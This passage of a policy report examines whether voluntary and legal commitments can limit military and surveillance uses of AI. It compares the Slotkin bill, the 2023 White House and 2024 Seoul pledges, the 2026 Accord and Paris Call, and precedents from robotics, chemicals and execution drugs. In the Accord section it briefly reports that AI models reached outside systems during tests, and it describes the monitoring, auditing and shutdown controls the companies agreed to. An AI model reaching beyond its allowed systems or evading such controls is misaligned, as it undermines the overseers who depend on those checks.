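A law that forbids the Pentagon to use AI in certain ways solves several of these problems. It binds the customer, so it applies even when the supplier is a company that would never have signed a pledge. Suppliers don't need to trust each other or agree on anything. They can also lobby for the law together, because the Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that antitrust law doesn't prohibit joint lobbying.

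Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* on 17 March, less than three weeks after the break between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put its own limits into the annual defence policy bill. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the committee's text largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the Republican majority accepted it.

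| | Anthropic's exceptions | Slotkin's bill | Senate committee's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No tracking or profiling of people in the US without an individual legal basis, whatever the source of the data | Less specific than other Democratic proposals |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment", unless the defence secretary grants a waiver | Appropriate human judgment, with supervision and a way to stop the system |
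| Nuclear weapons | Not covered | AI may not launch or detonate them | AI may not decide to launch or detonate them |

Slotkin's surveillance clause covers the purchased data that Amodei worried about. Her weapons clause is weaker than Anthropic's because the secretary can waive it for up to a year at a time. For each waiver, the secretary must certify that extraordinary circumstances require it and that the system makes no more errors than trained human operators. That test fits Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons quite well.

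The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" comes from a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons and has never had a clear definition, according to Liang. President Trump told the Pentagon on 5 June to rewrite that directive. Slotkin's bill refers to the January 2023 version, so a rewrite wouldn't loosen the bill.

Congress hadn't settled the matter by the autumn. The House passed its version of the defence bill by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). Its AI section is less detailed and leaves more to the Pentagon. In the Senate, a vote to begin debate had failed on 14 July, and the Democratic leader cited Iran and the bill's cost rather than AI. In mid-October Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, could still compare the House bill only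 with the Senate committee's text.

Even a strong version would leave gaps. Slotkin's bill covers only the Defense Department, so it wouldn't stop the FBI or a foreign government from using AI for surveillance. Much of the evidence of a breach would also be classified, although the Pentagon would have to notify Congress of each weapons waiver within five days.

A procurement rule is quicker to adopt than a law. If the Pentagon offered every supplier the same limits, as OpenAI says it asked the government to do, no company could win a contract by dropping them. But Hegseth's January order to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract was also a procurement rule. It made the terms uniform by removing the limits, and the next secretary could reverse it just as easily.

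### Objections

Some critics will see a shared commitment as a cartel disguised as ethics. Firms have often presented limits on competition as protection for the public, as the engineers did. One test is whether the firms profit from the agreement. A cartel restricts supply to make its members richer, while firms that jointly refuse a surveillance contract give up the fee. The suspicion is stronger for broad safety standards, because large companies could write rules that small ones can't afford to meet. Firms can reduce this suspicion by publishing the commitment, never discussing prices and letting any competitor join.

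A more serious objection is that private companies would be overruling an elected government. When one supplier refuses, the government can go to another. If every capable supplier refused the same lawful use, their unelected executives would have something close to a veto. The Pentagon had already made this complaint about Anthropic alone.

Senator Mark Kelly has defended contractors that set limits, calling this a "reasonable thing to expect from any contractor", according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). This answers the objection well for a single firm, but less convincingly for a pact of all the leading developers, particularly a private one. The objection loses most of its force if the firms ask Congress for a law, because elected representatives then decide. If Congress decides against them, the firms would have to accept that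 the rule had failed, but each could still refuse on its own.

Shared texts also tend to be weak, since the least willing signatory has the most power over the wording. The defence bill seems to illustrate this. The version that won Republican support contains less on surveillance than the bills that didn't, and the House version requires even less. A weak common rule can still help if it sets a minimum and firms remain free to do more. But customers may treat the minimum as the norm and see a supplier with stricter terms as unreasonable. Anthropic's promise to copy better precautions from its competitors works against this, but only for precautions that are little more burdensome for it than for the competitor.

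Finally, restraint may benefit foreign developers, or those that publish their models for anyone to download. An army can run a downloaded model on its own computers, where no supplier can object, so a pledge by the leading companies wouldn't prevent this. A law that binds the customer would apply whichever model the army used, which is another reason to prefer a law. Gan similarly found that a common rule on speed does far more than one developer's restraint.

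Foreign armies would still be free to do what American law prohibits. This hardly matters for domestic surveillance, since the United States gains no military advantage from watching its own citizens without a legal basis, but it matters a great deal for autonomous weapons. Slotkin's waiver would let the secretary respond if an adversary gained a dangerous lead, but secretaries could renew it every year. If they routinely waived the ban, suppliers would have little reason to think the red line was still in force.

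## How have shared commitments worked so far?

AI companies have mostly kept the shared commitments that were specific and easy to carry out, and have been slower to keep the rest. Nearly all of these commitments concern how firms test and guard their models, so they provide little evidence about whether a firm would refuse a customer. Other industries provide better evidence. For example, when drug makers refused to supply drugs for executions, they delayed many executions but didn't end the practice.

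### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies joined that September, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to let outsiders probe their models for weaknesses, to share information about dangers, to protect model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and to report publicly on what their models can and can't do.

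The White House did not assign anyone to check whether companies kept their voluntary commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did so in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, at 13%.

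Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some may have good security that they don't want to describe, and only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. Scores can also be too high, because the researchers relied on the companies' own documents. The scores are therefore a better measure of what companies disclose than of what they do.

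It is also unclear how much the commitments changed what companies did. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers. These companies had the staff and probably the motive to do much of what they promised without signing. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report six months after signing on what they did for each commitment, partly so that outsiders can tell whether signing made a difference.

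### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to set thresholds above which a risk would be intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

Twelve companies had a safety framework by December 2025. Two smaller companies, Magic and Naver, published theirs in summer 2024. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, Wildeford welcomed the new frameworks that Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI published before the summit, and asked where Mistral's was. Mistral, a French developer, had signed the commitments in Seoul. xAI had published only a draft, and it missed its own deadline for the final version by about three months.

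Having a deadline and a document that anyone can look up probably helped, since several companies published their frameworks just before the summit. The frameworks' content was weaker, and their median score, as mentioned earlier, was about 18%.

The promise not to deploy a model whose risks are too high has fared worst. In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic says that it can't commit to industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, which is hard to reconcile with that promise. But each company sets its own thresholds, so it can say that it never crossed one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a voluntary system that is eroding before governments have a durable replacement.

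No official body decides whether a company has broken a shared commitment. In August 2025, Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing safety details. Google said it was meeting its commitments, and the dispute went no further.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Several developers had recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

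1. internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour, including any hacking
2. an internal team that makes sure those controls work
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes problems.

The companies choose and hire the auditors. The government doesn't appoint one, and the Accord doesn't specify a common testing method, according to Business Standard. Auditors could therefore be tempted to be lenient, as the emissions study found with garages. An auditor with only six possible clients has good reason not to fail one. A published testing method would reduce this risk, and the companies have agreed to meet regularly to work on standards.

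Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties, and Gan notes that it leaves the speed of development untouched. It also had no deadlines until 3 December, when the signers met the government's AI task force and agreed to some. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The companies only "will aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of these dates has passed, so compliance cannot be measured yet.

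Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force, negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon and still calls the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic therefore has to discuss its safety controls with an official who is trying to keep its products off military systems, though nothing suggests he has used one role to further the other.

Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder and executives from Palantir attended the White House event but didn't sign the Accord (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly proposed and drafted it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). The Accord has no penalties, which is unsurprising for a text written by one of the companies it covers. Amodei signed but told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution"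 crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

### The Paris Call

Six weeks later, on 9 November, ten companies and six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and the countries are France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Accord and the Paris Call.

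The developers promised to disclose their models' known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, build ways to shut them down and strengthen internal oversight. The signatories will also publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a shared public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). If they do, outsiders could compare models without relying on each company's own account, which Wang and colleagues couldn't do. The governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers to report systemic risks, but not objectionable customers.

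The Paris Call has no shared risk limits, and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* says it isn't yet clear how anyone will enforce it. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power. The Paris Call is too recent for there to be any evidence of compliance.

### How the companies rate now

The Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026 is the latest broad rating of companies' safety practices. The table adds whether each company signed the Seoul commitments:

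| Company | Overall grade | Previous grade (winter 2025) | Safety frameworks | Signed at Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | D | D- | Yes, as Zhipu |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | D | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | D | F | No |
| Mistral | F | Not rated | F | Yes |

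Four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose. Signers did better on the whole, but the seven signers' grades for safety frameworks, which they had promised to produce, range from B- to F. Mistral got an F, as did DeepSeek, which never signed.

The grades need some caution because they are experts' judgements and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for stronger limits on AI. Four companies, including xAI and Mistral, didn't answer its survey, so the experts had less information. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral told AFP the framework doesn't suit its approach. Mistral publishes models for others to download and modify, which makes some safeguards impractical. This is a fair objection to the grading method, but it doesn't explain why a company would promise to publish a framework if it thought frameworks unsuitable.

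### Pledges about uses

Wang and colleagues drew 30 questions from the 2023 commitments, and none is about whether a company refuses any customer. The closest is about whether it reports inappropriate uses of its models. The Accord and the Paris Call deal with models that are dangerous or out of control, so they do not cover a surveillance system that works as its buyer intended.

In 2018 the Future of Life Institute organised a pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Google DeepMind signed, and so did Elon Musk as an individual. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported that Musk's SpaceX and xAI had entered the Pentagon's contest for voice-controlled drone swarms, which Google left after an ethics review. A swarm that follows spoken orders isn't necessarily an autonomous weapon, so this doesn't prove that Musk broke the pledge,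 and the pledge included no way to decide whether he had.

In a more specific pledge in October 2022, the robot makers Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and the Chinese company Unitree promised not to weaponise their general-purpose mobile robots, or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. They also promised to review customers' plans "when possible", and said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves.

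Nobody seems to have published evidence that any of the five Western signers has armed its robots since. Unitree's record is less clear. In May 2024 Chinese state television showed a robot dog with a rifle on its back during an exercise with Cambodia, and observers thought it looked like a Unitree model. Unitree said it didn't sell to the Chinese military. That may be true, because its robots are cheap and easy to buy through ordinary shops, but if so, a commitment that applies only "when possible" covers very few sales. An American company, Throwflame, has also sold a robot dog with a flamethrower for under $10,000, apparently built on a Unitree robot.

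The pledge mainly kept its signers out of the armed robot business. It did little to limit the supply of armed robots, because the companies most willing to make them never signed. Ghost Robotics, an American firm, let a gun maker show a rifle on its four-legged robot a year before the pledge. American forces have since tested armed versions, and the South Korean arms manufacturer LIG Nex1 agreed to buy a majority of the company. A Chinese state arms group showed its own armed "robot wolves" at an air show in November 2024.

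Boston Dynamics also backed a bill in Massachusetts to ban the sale and use of armed robots, with exceptions that included the military. The bill would have bound companies that hadn't signed, but it didn't pass in the session that ended in 2024.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry adopted the Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association required its members to accept codes of practice on matters such as pollution prevention and plant safety. Its members accounted for most American chemical production, so firms outside it were a much smaller problem than they were for the robot makers.

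Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used government data on toxic emissions from thousands of plants between 1987 and 1996, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Members didn't improve faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox blamed opportunism, meaning that a firm could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work, because nobody checked for this or punished it.

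Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later found a worse effect, estimating that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme. But they also found that membership cut plant accidents by roughly two-thirds.

A possible explanation is that an explosion destroys the firm's own plant and kills its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours, so members had a stronger selfish reason to follow the safety codes than the pollution codes. If this is right, commitments about doubtful projects are less likely to work, because the victims are usually outsiders. The AI pledges on dangerous models would have better prospects, since a model that hacks other companies also embarrasses and endangers its developer.

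The comparison is harder because firms choose whether to join. Lenox and Jennifer Nash (2003) compared four trade associations' programmes and found that dirtier firms were more likely to join Responsible Care, whereas a forestry programme that expelled violators attracted cleaner ones. A pledge without penalties can therefore appeal most to firms that need the reputation it gives them.

### Execution drugs

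The drug makers refused to supply executions one by one, without a joint pledge, under pressure from campaigners and European governments, until nearly all had refused. Hospira, the only American maker of the anaesthetic sodium thiopental, stopped making it in January 2011 after Italy, where it planned to produce the drug, demanded a guarantee that none would reach executioners. States switched to pentobarbital. That July its Danish maker, Lundbeck, began requiring buyers to promise not to pass it to prisons. The European Union restricted exports of such drugs in December 2011.

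When Pfizer imposed similar controls in May 2016, the campaign group Reprieve said that every manufacturer with federal approval for a potential execution drug had now blocked its sale for that purpose.

The refusal caused long delays. South Carolina, which couldn't get the drugs, executed nobody between May 2011 and September 2024. Ohio has had no executions since July 2018. Its governor, Mike DeWine, said that if the state used a company's drugs to kill prisoners, the company might stop selling it medicines for patients. Ohio needed those medicines more than it needed execution drugs, so the companies had much more power over the state than the execution drugs alone would have given them.

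But other states found ways around the refusal. Texas, Missouri and Georgia turned to compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order and had not promised to keep them out of executions. Many states passed laws to hide their suppliers' names, and South Carolina resumed executions after passing one. Others tried a different sedative, midazolam. In 2014 Clayton Lockett died 43 minutes after Oklahoma began his execution, and Joseph Wood took nearly two hours to die in Arizona. Alabama began using nitrogen gas in 2024, and South Carolina used a firing squad in 2025.

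The replacement sometimes did more harm than the original supplier would have. Supporters of the refusals can accept this and still answer that the delays kept many people alive for years, and that a drug company has no duty to make executions run smoothly.

The total effect of drug companies' refusals to supply executions is hard to measure. American executions fell from 43 in 2012 to 20 in 2016, but they had been falling since 1999, when there were 98, and courts and juries had also become more reluctant to use the death penalty. In 2025 there were more than 40 again. The refusals probably made the fall larger, but the rebound shows that a determined customer can eventually recover.

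### Where commitments succeeded

The five conditions for a shared commitment to hold included coverage, clarity, checking and consequences. The cases compare as follows:

| Commitment | Coverage | Clarity | Checking | Consequences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Most leading American developers | Often vague | None by government | None | Average score of 53% |
| Seoul, 2024 | 20 firms in several countries | Clear on publishing, vague on content | None by government | None | 12 frameworks by the end of 2025, some later weakened |
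| Accord, 2026 | Six firms, without Microsoft or Amazon | Dates, but no common test | Auditors the firms hire | None | Too early |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Ten firms, without Google or Meta | No risk limits | Outside evaluators | None | Too early |
| Robot makers, 2022 | Six firms, without Ghost Robotics | Fairly clear | Sellers' own reviews | None between signers | Apparently kept by most signers, little effect on supply |
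| Responsible Care | Most American production | Codes of practice, not pollution limits | No outside audits at first | None in practice | Fewer accidents, no faster cuts in pollution |
| Execution drugs | Every approved maker by 2016 | One use, easy to recognise | Distribution contracts | Lost supply, lawsuits | Long delays, then substitutes |

Responsible Care fell short despite wide coverage, as did the robot makers' commitment despite clear wording. The drug makers had nearly complete coverage and a clear rule against the use of their drugs in executions, and they enforced it against buyers and distributors instead of each other. In 2018, for example, hours before a planned execution in Nevada, the manufacturer Alvogen persuaded a judge to stop the state from using its midazolam. This kind of enforcement doesn't require rivals to trust each other or to retaliate by accepting the work themselves.

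AI developers could take similar action against a customer that uses their servers, but not against one that runs a delivered model on a classified network.

The drug makers also gave up very little, because prisons bought tiny amounts. In the two-firm example from the start of this report, if the contract is worth less than 7, a firm does better by refusing it, whatever its rival does. Contracts for execution drugs were probably of that kind, with small fees and terrible publicity. A Pentagon contract that leads to billions of dollars of further work is not. The case therefore shows what determined suppliers can achieve, but not that AI firms would be as determined.

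### Are weak pledges worth having?

Defenders of voluntary pledges argue that even a weak one sets a norm, prepares the way for law and gives employees something to cite.

There is some evidence that pledges build on each other. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) names the Seoul commitments among the efforts that laid the groundwork for it. Some pledges have also led to legislation. California's 2025 law on frontier developers requires the largest to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. A company can still loosen its framework, but it has to publish the change and its reasons. The law made a voluntary practice mandatory, and legislators would have found it harder to write without existing frameworks to copy.

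A pledge can also delay a law by making it look unnecessary. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz (2019) tested this in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, using experiments with voters, activists and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. So wide coverage, which helps strong commitments work, may also help weak ones avert regulation.

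The timing of the Accord fits that worry. A week before Trump signed it, the Dutch government published a call from the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing of frontier models (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Trump instead told AI companies to police themselves. The Accord allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to IANS, but sets no date. Trump opposed new AI rules anyway, so the Accord may have given him a justification without changing the outcome. Amazon's and Microsoft's pauses on selling facial recognition to police didn't lead to a federal law either.

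Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, does not object to the content of the Paris Call. But he told Global News, in *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, that he expects it to fail unless regulators follow up, "because it hasn't worked before". The record of the AI pledges mostly supports him, but twelve companies did publish frameworks, and at least some of them probably would not have done so without a public deadline.

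The argument about employees has the least evidence. Google's staff could quote the company's own principles until it deleted the relevant passages in 2025. A shared text has the advantage that no single company can delete it. But when Google's employees objected to the classified contract in April 2026, none of the industry's main AI pledges mentioned surveillance or military customers, so the employees had no shared promise to hold the company to.
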